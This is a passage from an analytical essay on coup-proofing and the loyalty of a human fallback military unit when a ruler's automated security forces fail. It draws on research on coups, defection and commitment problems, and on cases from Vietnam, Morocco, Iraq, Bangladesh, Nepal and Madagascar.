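One part of South Vietnam's army, the 1st Division, did train and fight well. It was stationed near the border with the North, close to the enemy and far from Saigon. Talmadge considered it almost indistinguishable from a North Vietnamese unit, and argued that rulers can risk having good soldiers in places where it would be difficult to launch a coup.

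Distance did not make the division obedient, however. During the Buddhist and student protests of 1964 to 1966, several of its commanders sided with the protesters against the government. They were too far away to seize the palace, but they could refuse to protect the government from a crowd.

A ruler who wants protection in the capital can't get it from soldiers on a distant border. *Capital Cities, Conflict, and Misgovernance* (Campante, Do and Guimaraes, 2014) found that conflict is more likely to break out, and to dislodge a ruler, close to the capital. This explains why rulers send soldiers away, but it also means that a ruler would most need them there if the automated forces failed. The unit would have to travel to the capital when traffic systems and automated transport might also be down. A base two hours' drive away, with old trucks and human drivers, might be a reasonable compromise,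 though the unit would arrive too late to stop a crowd already at the gates.

Distance from the capital may also affect how well soldiers fight. *Capital gains* (2026) treats it as a handicap for government troops and argues that the size of the handicap depends on how much the ruler counterbalances. This would matter mainly to a ruler who needed human soldiers to hold the provinces as well as the palace.

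### What the controls cost in war

Statistical work suggests that South Vietnam's difficulties were part of a wider pattern. In *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) argued that coup-proofing damages leadership, initiative and coordination between units. They found that the more coup-proofing a country did compared with its opponent, the worse it fought. In Sudduth's account of the result, attackers that had done more coup-proofing than the defender lost more soldiers for each enemy soldier they killed.

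Their index of coup-proofing is based on the number and size of a country's separate ground forces, so we can learn little from it about locked ammunition or frequent changes of commander. The wars were also between states, while a fallback unit might face only a crowd. Poor coordination between tanks and artillery would hardly matter then. Poor leadership and lack of initiative would still be serious problems, because there might be nobody able to send the unit new orders.

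Weak armies may also encourage rebellion. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, found that African states with more counterweights were more likely to suffer civil conflict. Such states often have excellent soldiers in their presidential guards, but Powell (2017) argued that rulers who fear a coup won't send those guards away from the capital to fight rebels.

Iraqi rulers have made both choices. In 1986, with Iran's army about 100 kilometres from Baghdad, Saddam Hussein reversed almost all his coup-proofing. He expanded the Republican Guard, gave it advanced training and sent it to fight, while a new Special Republican Guard stayed in the capital. In 2014, up to 30,000 Iraqi soldiers fled from about 800 Islamic State fighters. Prime Minister Nuri al-Maliki directly controlled around 10,000 well-trained special forces, but that August he posted elite troops around Baghdad, amid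 rumours of a coup. He was also under pressure to resign, and he gave up office within days of the deployment.

Powell tested the argument on 107 authoritarian countries between 1971 and 2011. He measured coup-proofing with Pilster and Böhmelt's index, which runs from 1 to 5.6 with a median of 1.6, and estimated each country's yearly risk of a coup attempt from its wealth, economic growth, military spending and similar factors. He estimated that in a heavily coup-proofed country, with a score of 3, the yearly chance of a new civil conflict rose from 1.5% to 2.7% when the risk of a coup attempt reached 10%, and to 5.8% at 20%. By his estimates, the same increase in coup risk did not make conflict more likely in a country with the median score.

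The result fits Powell's explanation, but the data don't show where the guards were or why rulers kept them there. He also used one-tailed tests. Under the usual two-tailed tests, which are harder to pass, the results in some of his models would narrowly miss significance at the 5% level.

Powell's explanation involves two human forces, one that the ruler fears and one that he trusts. A ruler with only one fallback unit fears the same soldiers he needs. Sending them to fight in a province would at least get them away from the palace. Working machines could ease Powell's problem by fighting the rebels while the trusted guards stayed home. If the machines all failed at once, a ruler with both a fallback unit and a trusted palace guard would face Maliki's choice again, and would probably keep the guard in the capital.

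Saddam and Hassan both loosened their controls when the danger from outside grew serious enough, but they had months or years to retrain soldiers and reorganise commands. Talmadge argues that rulers usually put preventing coups first because wars, insurgencies and protests develop slowly enough for them to correct a mistake. A ruler whose machines fail suddenly with a hostile crowd outside would not have that time. Rulers who still put preventing coups first will keep the human unit too weak and won't discover the mistake in time to fix it.

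### Who opens the armoury?

People guarded Hassan's ammunition, and they could have opened the depots by hand during a power cut. A ruler with an automated force might prefer to use machines, because they can't join a plot. Electronic locks could secure the ammunition, the unit could be required to obey only orders sent over a secure network, and its vehicles could need a digital permit to move. The unit would then be nearly harmless while these systems worked, but it would be useless if they failed along with the rest of the machines.

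In the earlier yearly calculation, which used invented numbers, the unit cut the ruler's chance of falling during a grave failure from 50% to 28%. Suppose an electronic lock has an even chance of jamming shut in the same failure, and that soldiers without ammunition neither defend the ruler nor overthrow him. His chance of falling then averages 39%, so the lock removes half the unit's value. If the soldiers are more dangerous to the ruler than the outsiders are, the same lock only halves the harm they do. The lock would help mainly in normal times, when the automated force should already make a coup difficult.

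Designers could instead make the locks open when the machines fail. The soldiers would then get their ammunition just as the ruler's other defences disappeared, and anyone who could cause an outage could also arm the unit. A timer that released the ammunition after twelve hours without a signal from the ruler would keep the unit unarmed during short outages. But a crowd could take the palace in less than twelve hours, and plotters could arm the unit by blocking the signal for that long.

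Separate guards who hold the armoury keys might work better than either kind of lock, because they can refuse a commander who seems to be plotting. Suppose the unit would turn on the ruler in 40% of failures. If it had free access to ammunition, keeping it would raise his chance of falling to 52%, so he would be better off without the unit. If the guards would open the armoury 90% of the time for a loyal unit but only 30% of the time for a disloyal one, his chance of falling would drop to about 40%, and the unit would be worth keeping.

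That example assumes that the guards can judge the commander's intentions and have none of their own. In 1971 even the cadets may not have known what their officers intended. The guards could also join the plot, sell the keys, or use the ammunition to take over themselves. Separate keys would still make a coup harder, because two groups would have to agree to it, but both groups would also have to agree before anyone could defend the ruler.

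As a compromise, a ruler could let the unit keep a few hours' worth of ammunition and lock up the rest. The cadets at Skhirat might have done more damage if they had not run out. But even a small supply could be enough for a coup, since coups are often over within a day, and it could be too little for a fallback unit that may have to hold out until repairs are finished.

### Would AI surveillance help?

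A ruler who could see what soldiers were planning might not need to disarm them. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI surveillance of soldiers prevents coups, so the case for it rests on reasoning and a loose comparison with secret police. Mehrl and Choulis (2023), in *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression*, describe how informers for the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, worked inside the ministries, the army and the Stasi itself. They suggest that autocracies with secret police may face fewer coups, but they tested only the link with violent repression, and found more of it where secret police existed. They also point out that secret police have a reason to exaggerate threats, since a ruler who feels safe may abolish them. Replacing informers with software would remove the informers' own reason to exaggerate, but the agency or company running the software would still have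 a job to protect.

AI could plausibly monitor every soldier's messages, movements and meetings at once. If it caught most plots early, the ruler could risk giving the unit ammunition, regular training and a permanent commander. Officers would also be left without a plan or a list of people they could trust when the automated systems failed. If Singh is right about coordination, they might then need a day or two to organise a coup. That delay would protect the ruler in a six-hour outage but not in a two-week one.

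A failure that disabled the automated weapons might also disable the surveillance, leaving the soldiers unwatched. Giving the surveillance its own power, software and supplier would make this less likely. But surveillance could only warn the ruler about a plot, and he would still need somebody to arrest the plotters. Battery-powered recorders might deter some soldiers, because the ruler could identify them later. Soldiers who expected to win would be less afraid of this, because they would then control the recordings.

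Constant surveillance would also discourage the unit from preparing for its job. Its officers need to discuss which roads to block, who will hold the palace gates and how to get into the armoury without power. On a recording, that conversation would sound much like a coup plot, and careful officers would avoid it, as some of Diem's generals avoided planning operations. The ruler could order exercises with the machines and the surveillance switched off, so that the soldiers could practise openly. But the officers could also use these unmonitored exercises to find out who would follow them.

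## What could a human unit do while the machines were not working?

When the machines stop, the officers of a human fallback unit still have to decide whether to defend the ruler, stand aside, join the ruler's opponents, or take power themselves, even if the ruler has spent years restricting the unit. Joining the opponents could hurt the ruler more than standing aside, because the soldiers would bring weapons and training that a crowd or rebel army might lack.

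### Why soldiers might do nothing

Paine argued that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, and only secondarily because they might stage a coup. A competent army can expect to keep its place because the next ruler will also need soldiers, so it has little reason to fight for the old one. It has more reason to fight when a radical movement threatens everyone at the top of the regime, including officers. Loyalty depends on how strong the outsiders are in McMahon and Slantchev's model, while in Paine's account it depends on what those outsiders would do to the army if they won.

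An example with invented numbers shows how this could apply to a fallback unit. As in the earlier calculation, outsiders win half the time if the unit stands aside and a fifth of the time if it fights. The soldiers value their place under the ruler at 0.6, on a scale where 0 is prison or death and 1 is ruling the country. Firing on a crowd subtracts 0.1 whether they win or lose, because of the casualties and the risk of prosecution. Fighting and losing is otherwise worth 0. Defending the ruler is then worth 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.38.

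If the soldiers stand aside and the ruler survives, he punishes them, which leaves them with 0.2. If the outsiders win, the soldiers get w, the value of whatever place the new rulers give them. Standing aside is worth 0.5w + 0.1, and the soldiers defend the ruler only if w is below 0.56. They would stay in barracks if a moderate opposition that wanted to keep a competent unit offered them 0.6, but they would fight revolutionaries who meant to shoot the officers.

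A machine failure would also give the soldiers an excuse for not defending the ruler. They could claim that the order never arrived, that the trucks would not start or that the armoury door had jammed, and the ruler might be unable to prove otherwise. If the excuse raises what they keep under a surviving ruler from 0.2 to 0.5, they will defend him only if w is below 0.26. The ruler could remove the excuse with a standing order to march to the palace whenever the unit loses contact for an hour. But an officer planning a coup could use the same order to march there, and nobody would have grounds to stop him.

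The controls described in the previous section may make this problem worse. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found that security forces were more likely to defect during protests where the ruler had used a broad set of coup-proofing measures, and suggested that this helps explain why regimes that look very stable can collapse quickly. The cause might partly run the other way, since rulers with unreliable soldiers have more reason to coup-proof. Even so, soldiers whose ruler locks up their ammunition and fills their barracks with informers probably won't be eager to help him in an emergency.

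How a ruler guards against coups probably matters too. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* summarises research by Christoph Dworschak, who distinguished forces that a ruler divides to prevent coups from forces divided because they specialise in different jobs. The reason for the division affects how likely soldiers think an uprising is to win, and therefore whether they join it.

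Standing aside is common enough that researchers count it as a form of defection. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, reported that defection is much more likely in response to nonviolent tactics than violent ones, and that widespread defection ends a nonviolent campaign fairly quickly. Violent uprisings last about two and a half times as long on average.

The kind of disloyalty also depends on whether the campaign is violent. Soldiers facing a nonviolent campaign are more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while those facing a violent one are more likely to desert or change sides. So if an unarmed crowd reached the palace during a machine failure, the ruler should worry most about a unit failing to turn up.

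Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues (2026), in *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013*, have since compiled a dataset of such behaviour. It covers countries where a campaign against the government was already under way, so its desertion rates are little evidence of what soldiers would do if a bad software update stopped the machines at a time without unrest.

### Backing the side they expect to win

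Each of these choices depends partly on who the soldiers think will win. That guess is central to Naunihal Singh's theory of coups in *Seizing Power*. Singh sees a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. An officer on the losing side may face a firing squad, so he tries to work out which side the other officers will back.

Singh interviewed officers who had been on both sides of coups in Ghana. Most told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose (Orbach 2017, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*). They thought about their own interests and their responsibility for their men, and chose the side more likely to win. Singh therefore advises plotters who seize a radio station to announce that they have already won and that the rest of the army is with them, rather than explain why they are right. If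 enough officers believe the announcement, they will side with the plotters and make it true.

In July 2023, Niger's presidential guard overthrew President Bazoum without having to defeat the much larger army. The guard detained him, and that evening officers from several services announced together on television that his rule was over. The army's command endorsed them the next day, saying it wanted to avoid a deadly clash between the forces.

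High rank makes such an announcement easier to believe. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) covers the leaders of 474 coup attempts between 1950 and 2020. Senior officers led 46% of the attempts with identifiable leaders and had the highest success rate. About 36% of attempts by mid-ranking and junior officers succeeded, according to the version of the paper in Eschenauer-Engler's dissertation, *The Military and Autocratic Regime Crises* (2023). Since roughly half of all attempts succeed, the rate for senior officers must be around 60 to 70%.

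The commander of a fallback unit might be a colonel, which would normally put him in the less successful group of coup leaders. But Eschenauer-Engler and Herre count colonels as senior officers in armies without generals. In Mauritania, where colonel was the highest rank for many years, colonels and lieutenant colonels led all six coup attempts between 1978 and 2005. If machines had replaced most of an army, a colonel might likewise be the most senior officer who still commanded people.

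Political position may matter as much as rank. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found that coups by officers in the political elite were much more likely to succeed than coups by officers outside it. They class Gamal Abdel Nasser, an Egyptian colonel, as an outsider in the 1952 coup and an insider in the 1954 coup, because by then he sat on the ruling junta. A ruler might therefore prefer a fallback commander with no seat in government and few friends there. But if the ruler died while the machines were not working, other officials would have little reason to follow that commander's orders.

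The historical success rates may not apply to a machine failure, because plotters usually choose when to act. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, models them as acting as soon as their chances of success justify the risk of execution. In that model, the success rate reflects how much risk plotters will accept and is a poor measure of the regime's strength. Officers surprised by a machine failure haven't chosen their moment and may have no plan.

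In Capozza's model, an actor's weight in a coup comes from arms, command and closeness to power, and extra numbers add nothing. A fallback unit with ammunition, posted near the palace, would have all three. It might also have very few other soldiers to persuade. Singh's theory is about armies with many units, each waiting to see what the rest will do. If only one armed human unit is left in the capital, much of the coordination has to happen among its few company commanders, who probably eat together, rather than between units.

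Orbach, a historian of the plots against Hitler, thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology. In February 1936 more than a thousand Japanese soldiers under junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and in the first hours some senior officers seemed ready to join them. The emperor demanded that the army put down the revolt, and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if his generals did not. After that, nobody important could support the rebels. A ruler whom soldiers revere might survive a machine failure for the same reason, but such a ruler also has less need of machines.

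Orbach also objects that Singh studied only coups between 1950 and 2000 and that seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana. Both are fair criticisms of how widely the theory applies, but Orbach's own cases from Germany and Japan mostly support the claim that officers watch one another.

### Who knows that the machines have stopped?

In many failures, the engineers and operators would learn first and tell the ruler's office. The human unit might hear later, or notice that the patrol vehicles outside had stopped moving. In the meantime, the ruler would have to decide how much to tell his soldiers, because asking them to guard the palace would reveal that it needed more protection.

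It also matters whether each soldier knows what the others know. Singh's argument owes much to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

Suppose a coup needs all three of a unit's company commanders, and each will act only if he is at least 70% sure that both of the others will. All three have noticed that the machines near them are down, but each thinks there is an 80% chance that any other commander has noticed too. He therefore puts the chance that both have noticed at 64% and does not act, although all three would have liked to. If they all hear the same announcement of the failure and know that the others have heard it, they no longer have to guess whether the others know.

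By calling for help, the ruler could reveal to everyone that the machines had stopped working. He might do better to contact each company separately and call it an exercise, or admit only to a local fault. That would work for an hour or two at most if the machines were standing motionless in every street, where soldiers and protesters could see them and see that others had noticed too.

The attempt to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944 shows how uncertainty can help plotters for a time. For several hours many officers did not know whether he was alive, and the plotters' assurances that the whole army had joined them were somewhat persuasive. But the plotters never took the radio stations. Late in the afternoon the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced on the radio that Hitler had survived, and even supporters of the plot began to desert it.

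What a human unit did during a machine failure would depend mainly on how soon its officers expected the machines to work again. A believable promise that the machines would be running in an hour would protect the ruler, because few officers would start a coup they couldn't finish in that time. A rumour that the damage was permanent would help anyone who wanted to replace him. The chief engineer's estimate would therefore matter a great deal, even though the engineer might not know how long the repairs would take.

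An outage that also cut communications would change who could make such announcements. During Turkey's 2016 coup attempt, the plotters seized a major television station and declared victory, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through a video call on a mobile phone. Orbach concluded that no single broadcast can settle a coup in a country with so many channels. But if an outage silenced most of them, whoever held the last working transmitter would have the kind of advantage plotters had in the 1960s. Soldiers in one barracks could still talk face to face, while a ruler who depended on the network might be unable to reach anyone outside the building.

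### How long would it last?

Two recent outages give some idea of how widely a software failure can spread and how long it can last, though neither involved police robots or a political crisis.

On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost systems, and Britain's Sky News went off the air for part of the morning. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the crashed computers could not download a repair, so technicians had to restart many by hand. About 97% of the affected systems were running again by 25 July and about 99% by 29 July. Fewer than 1% of all Windows computers crashed, because the update reached only those that used CrowdStrike's software and were online at the time.

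SpaceX's Starlink service, which had more than six million customers, failed around the world for about two and a half hours on 24 July 2025. The company blamed internal software that ran its core network. A Ukrainian drone commander reported that the service was down along the entire front.

A human unit could seize a ruler in two and a half hours. The cadets at Skhirat held King Hassan for about that long. But plotters also need support from the rest of the state, and that can take longer to settle. The July 1944 plot ended within about twelve hours of the bomb, Niger's plotters needed about a day to get the army's endorsement, and the August 1991 attempt against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after three days. If an automated force failed for as long as Starlink did, the machines would probably be working again while most officials were still deciding whom to support.

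At the start, the officers would not know whether the failure would be short or long. If most failures end within a few hours, a sensible plotter would wait, because the machines might be repaired before the coup was finished. If they were still not working after those first few hours, he could infer that the failure was probably a long one. The danger of a coup might therefore be fairly low at first and rise through the first night. This applies to officers without a prior plan, since those who had sabotaged the machines would know how badly they had damaged them.

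The CrowdStrike outage also suggests that machines might return a few at a time. In the adapted version of McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general facing a moderate threat stayed loyal as long as about half of the ruler's defences still worked. If engineers could restart the machines around the palace first, and the soldiers let them through, the ruler might be safe well before the repair was complete.

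### Five crises in which soldiers became decisive

No human unit has yet faced a collapse of automated police. But in five countries since 2011, the police or other forces a leader relied on lost control of the streets, and another armed body had to decide what to do.

In Tunisia, protests began after a street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire on 17 December 2010. President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali depended on his police much more than on his small army, and over the next four weeks the police lost control of one town after another. The army moved into the cities but did not shoot to save him. The army chief became a hero because of a story that he had refused an order to fire, although it is doubtful that he ever received such an order. On the afternoon of 14 January 2011, Samir Tarhouni, the head of a police anti-terrorism unit, took about a dozen men to Tunis airport and detained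 relatives of the president's wife. Confused reports of a mutiny spread among officials. Ben Ali flew to Saudi Arabia that evening, and civilians formed the next government.

Egypt's police gave way much faster. Protests inspired by Tunisia's began on 25 January 2011, and by the evening of the 28th crowds had driven the police from the streets of Cairo, even though the government had shut down the internet and mobile phone networks. President Hosni Mubarak sent in the army. Its tanks surrounded the main square, but the soldiers mostly watched. On 31 January the army announced that it would not use force against the people. Its senior generals took power from Mubarak on 11 February, two weeks after the police collapsed.

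In Bangladesh in July 2024, students protested against a quota for government jobs, and police and supporters of the ruling party killed hundreds of people. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina declared a curfew and deployed the army to enforce it. On the night of 4 August the army chief, Waker-uz-Zaman, and his generals decided that their soldiers would not fire on civilians. Huge crowds marched on Hasina's residence the next day, and she fled to India. The army chief announced that an interim government would replace her, and the economist Muhammad Yunus took office as its leader on 8 August.

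Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms on 4 September 2025. On 8 September, at least 19 people died when police opened fire on young protesters. Crowds burned parliament and government offices the next day, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. The army had flown ministers to safety by helicopter but kept most of its troops off the streets until that night, after Oli had resigned. It then deployed in force and helped to arrange talks between the protesters and the president. Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, became interim prime minister on 12 September.

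Protests about water shortages and power cuts started in Madagascar on 25 September 2025, and President Andry Rajoelina used the gendarmerie against the protesters. On 11 October CAPSAT, an army personnel and administration unit, urged other soldiers to refuse orders to shoot and joined the crowds in the capital. The next day it declared that it commanded all the armed forces and installed its own choice as their chief. Part of the gendarmerie also changed sides. Rajoelina left the country, and on 14 October Colonel Michael Randrianirina of CAPSAT announced that the military had taken power.

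CAPSAT's declaration is a good example of what Singh calls "making a fact", which Australian Outlook explains as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined. CAPSAT wasn't a combat unit, but it had weapons and a base on the edge of the capital. It had also done this before, when it helped bring Rajoelina himself to power in 2009. A ruler who kept a fallback unit because it had once put him in office would be trusting soldiers who knew how to install another ruler.

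None of the five armies fought to the end for the leader, but the sample includes only leaders who fell. Eschenauer-Engler recounts how soldiers and police crushed protests in China in 1989, in Syria in 2011 and in Iran in 2022. The five cases are more useful for showing how soldiers behave after deciding not to fight. Armies that stood aside often intervened later. Egypt's army watched for two weeks and then took power, and Nepal's stayed back until the prime minister had resigned and then oversaw the choice of his replacement.

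These cases also give some idea of how long such decisions take. Hasina fell about a day after her generals decided not to shoot, Oli about a day after the police opened fire, and Rajoelina's government three days after CAPSAT's mutiny. All three intervals were longer than the Starlink outage but much shorter than the ten days it took to repair nearly all the computers that CrowdStrike had crashed.

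These were standing forces with ammunition, vehicles, officers who knew one another, and commanders whose names the public recognised. Bangladesh's soldiers had been on the streets for two weeks before their generals decided what to do. A few hundred fallback troops with locked ammunition and a newly appointed commander might not be able to do what those armies did, and certainly not in the first hour. Tarhouni's dozen men at the airport were closer in size to such a unit, but they mattered because nobody knew who was behind them and Ben Ali's other defences were already failing.

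Another difference is that the police in these countries did not recover within a few hours and go back to work for the same leader. Repaired machines might, so soldiers in an automated state would have more reason to hesitate. The next section covers whether anything they won in the meantime would last.

### When the machines have changed hands

Everything so far assumes that the machines have stopped. If someone else has taken control of them, the unit may have no leverage.

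A human unit's leverage depends on how much it can change the outcome. In the outage example, a loyal unit lowers the ruler's chance of falling from 50% to 20%, so he should be willing to promise it a lot. But if a usurper has captured the whole automated force, the unit might lower that chance only from 97% to 95%. The ruler would then gain little from the soldiers' help, and the usurper has little reason to promise them much either, since he expects to win without it.

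The unit would have more to bargain with if it held something the usurper needed, such as the ruler himself or a control room. A foreign attacker who had captured the machines might want local soldiers to make a new government look less foreign. The unit would matter most if the usurper had captured only some of the machines. If each side had half of them, a few hundred soldiers could decide the outcome, and both sides would try to win them over.

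If the machines were misbehaving and nobody controlled them, the unit would have no opponent to bargain with. It could bargain with the ruler, but only if it could do something about the machines, for example by cutting their power.

The soldiers may not be able to tell whether a motionless vehicle at the palace gate has crashed or is waiting for orders from someone who has seized control of it. Officers who wrongly assumed it had crashed and led their troops into the open could lose the unit in minutes. Cautious officers would keep their troops under cover until they knew more, but in an ordinary outage this would leave the ruler undefended when he most needed them.

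## Would concessions won during a failure last once the machines were repaired?

Officers who can decide whether the ruler survives an outage can ask for almost anything in return, such as back pay, the dismissal of a hated minister, the release of prisoners or a say in how he uses the machines. He would have every reason to agree, since he may not survive without the soldiers. But once engineers restart the machines, he no longer needs the soldiers, resents the concessions and has the force to cancel them. This is a severe commitment problem. The officers can see it coming, so they may doubt his promises and refuse to help, even if he means to keep his word.

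### What a temporary favour is worth

The best-known theory of such bargains is about voting rights. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argued that nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people, who would then tax them, because the poor could threaten a revolution, but only at certain times.

In their model of a rich elite and a poor majority, the poor would lose more than they gained from a revolution in most periods, but in a fraction q of periods revolution becomes attractive. The elite can then hand out money while the danger lasts, or extend the vote, which lets the poor set taxes from then on. If dangerous periods are rare, the poor expect the money to stop soon and would rather revolt, so the elite has to give them the vote. If dangerous periods are frequent, money is enough, because the poor will soon be able to demand it again.

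Acemoglu and Robinson's argument implies that a better organised opposition is less likely to win lasting reform. They pointed to Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century. Its workers got a welfare state, but full democracy came only in 1919. Britain's labour movement was weaker, and its elite extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told parliament in 1831, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow."

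A human fallback unit is powerful only during failures, which may be very rare, so on this theory it should turn down temporary favours and demand something lasting. An invented example shows how much difference the frequency of failures makes. Suppose the ruler grants a concession worth x to the soldiers in any year when the machines fail, and withdraws it when they are repaired. The soldiers have a discount factor of 0.95, meaning that they value a benefit next year at 95% of the same benefit now. If each later year brings a failure with probability q, the concession is worth:

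x[1 + 0.95q/0.05]

The 1 is this year's payment, and the rest is the expected value of all later payments. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the same formula gives the most that the elite can offer without giving up power.

| How long the concession lasts | Value to the soldiers |
|---|---|
| Only in failure years, one year in fifty (q = 0.02) | 1.38x |
| Only in failure years, one year in five (q = 0.2) | 4.8x |
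| Only in failure years, every other year (q = 0.5) | 10.5x |
| Permanently | 20x |

If seizing power is worth 5x to the soldiers after allowing for the risk, temporary concessions satisfy them only when q is above about 0.21. With one failure in fifty years, the ruler would have to pay about 3.6 times as much in each failure to keep them loyal. The elite in the model can't do that, because taxes can raise only a limited amount in one period. A real ruler might manage it by emptying the treasury, though the outage could also have stopped the banks.

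The soldiers don't need to be certain a promise will last. If they think there is a 19% chance that the ruler will keep a permanent concession, and otherwise expect him to honor it only during failures, the promise is worth 5x to them. But if seizing power is worth 15x, they need to be about 73% sure he will keep the concession for the promise to be worth as much. The commitment problem is therefore mild for a unit with poor prospects of ruling and severe for one that could easily take over.

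Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected their proposition on when the elite extends the vote, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) is a comment on that correction. The sums above only add up payments, so they don't depend on the proposition.

### Would the ruler respect a lasting institution?

The vote is a lasting concession in this model because Acemoglu and Robinson assumed that the elite could never take it back. They argued that excluding people becomes difficult once political parties have formed. But they also describe a reversal in France, where revolution brought universal male suffrage in 1848 and 1849, new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon staged a coup the next year.

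Acemoglu and Robinson dropped the assumption in a companion paper, *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000), where the rich can overthrow a democracy. They are most likely to do so in a recession, when a coup disrupts less economic activity. The poor would like to prevent a coup by promising low taxes, but the rich expect taxes to rise again once the danger has passed. Argentina's democracy fell to a coup in 1930, and the country moved in and out of democracy until 1983.

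An institution won in a crisis lasts if the people it benefits can still defend it afterwards, or if abolishing it would do rulers too much harm. Voters were still numerous after the crisis, and they could strike or riot. A fallback unit would have only a few hundred people and a signed agreement with which to defend its concessions, in a city full of working machines.

The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. *Workers of the World, Unite!* covers Europe from 1820 to 1938, uses revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened each elite was, and finds strong support for the idea that the threat of revolution led to wider suffrage. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2016) studies the local assemblies that Russia created in 1864. Peasants received less representation in districts where unrest had been more frequent,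 as Acemoglu and Robinson would predict. But later redistribution did not fit the idea that representation worked as a commitment.

That second finding matters more for a fallback unit. Even if fear makes rulers grant institutions, those institutions may not bind them. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, doubted even that rulers usually choose such concessions, and attributed much of the spread of democracy to their errors. A tired, badly informed ruler could give away more than he needed to during an outage, then try to correct the mistake a week later.

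Other researchers have asked what makes a concession hard to reverse. Fearon and Francois (2021) studied transitions in which an outgoing elite, such as an army, allows elections. They argued that constitutional vetoes protect the old elite only if it also keeps control of sources of income that its opponents can't seize just by changing the law. Similarly, Meng argued in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain a dictator only when they give other elites access to the state, which strengthens those elites as potential challengers.

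In an automated state, the equivalent would be control over part of the automated force. The soldiers could demand a cryptographic key without which the machines could not enter the capital, or their own small force of machines with separate software. Either would be worth far more to them than a signed promise. But they would probably need the ruler's programmers to set it up, and might not be able to tell whether the programmers had left a way around it.

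The ruler would also resist this kind of concession the most, because it gives the soldiers power that outlasts the failure. Paine pointed out that sharing power can make a ruler's promises believable but can also increase the threat to him. A ruler might reasonably decide to risk facing the crowd rather than give his guards permanent power over his machines.

Some concessions need no institution to protect them because nobody can undo them. Prisoners who have left the country are hard to recapture, and a published list of secret detention sites can't be made secret again. Officers can send their families abroad with the money they are paid. Soldiers who understood the commitment problem would therefore ask for things the ruler could deliver before the machines were repaired. They might end up rich or safe, but these one-time gains wouldn't stop the ruler's next abuse.

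### Supporters who can punish together

Rulers sometimes keep expensive promises for decades, even though no judge could force them to. Myerson (2008) offered an explanation in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*. In the model, a ruler collects a steady income and faces challengers who arrive at random. He needs captains to fight each challenger, and they fight because he promises to pay them from then on. Once he has won, he is tempted to keep the money.

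The captains' possible responses to being cheated restrain the ruler. Under an "absolute" ruler, each captain deals with him alone, so a cheated captain leaves and the others never hear about it. With what Myerson calls a weak court, the captains meet and learn of the cheating, and they all refuse to fight for the ruler when the next challenger arrives, though he keeps the entire income until then. With a strong court, the captains can bring him down at once.

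A fallback unit would be a weak court at best. While the machines work, all it can do is threaten not to help in the next failure. Myerson proved that the share of income a ruler with a weak court can believably promise his supporters is less than:

pλ/(δ + λ)

p is the ruler's chance of beating a challenger, λ is the average number of challengers a year, and δ is the rate at which everyone discounts the future. In Myerson's numerical example, δ is 0.05 and a challenger comes once in five years on average. With even odds in each fight, the limit is 40% of the ruler's income. It falls to 14% if challengers come once in fifty years, and to about 2% if they come once in five hundred years.

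When a ruler has a strong court, the share of his income that his captains receive hardly depends on how often challengers come. In Myerson's example they receive 83%, and by the same formula they would still receive 78% if challengers came only once in fifty years. Supporters therefore gain much more from being able to punish the ruler in ordinary times than from being able to abandon him in a rare emergency.

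Myerson argued that a ruler accepts a court that could depose him because he can't recruit enough captains without one, and so would lose to a rival who can. Automation would weaken that pressure, because a ruler doesn't have to promise machines anything. He would still have to make believable promises to the programmers, commanders and suppliers behind them, so a strong court might survive in an automated state, though its members would probably be the people who run the machines rather than troops.

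The controls described in an earlier section have a drawback. A ruler who uses informers and surveillance to keep officers from talking to one another becomes an absolute ruler in Myerson's sense, because he can cheat them one at a time. The officers know this, so they are less likely to believe his promises when he needs their help.

Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, reached a similar conclusion about parties, legislatures and advisory councils under dictators. These bodies help a dictator share power with his allies by reducing secrecy, so the allies can more easily tell whether he is keeping the bargain. But they work only if the allies can credibly threaten to rebel, and they become useless or break down when the dictator grows too strong. A joint council of ministers and officers, set up on the first night of an outage, might work well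 until the machines came back.

### When power is about to shift

Soldiers who expect the ruler to break his word may act first. Robert Powell (2006; not the Powell who studied coup-proofing) began *War as a Commitment Problem* with a puzzle. Fighting destroys things, so some peaceful division should usually leave both sides better off, yet wars still happen. One common explanation is that the sides misjudge each other. Powell showed that they may fight even when both know everything, if power is about to shift far enough and fast enough.

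The side that is temporarily stronger can secure a good, lasting share by fighting. Powell argued that the weaker side has to offer at least as much to prevent this. It can't give that much at once, so it has to promise future concessions, which it will want to stop making when it recovers. The stronger side foresees this and attacks while it still has the advantage.

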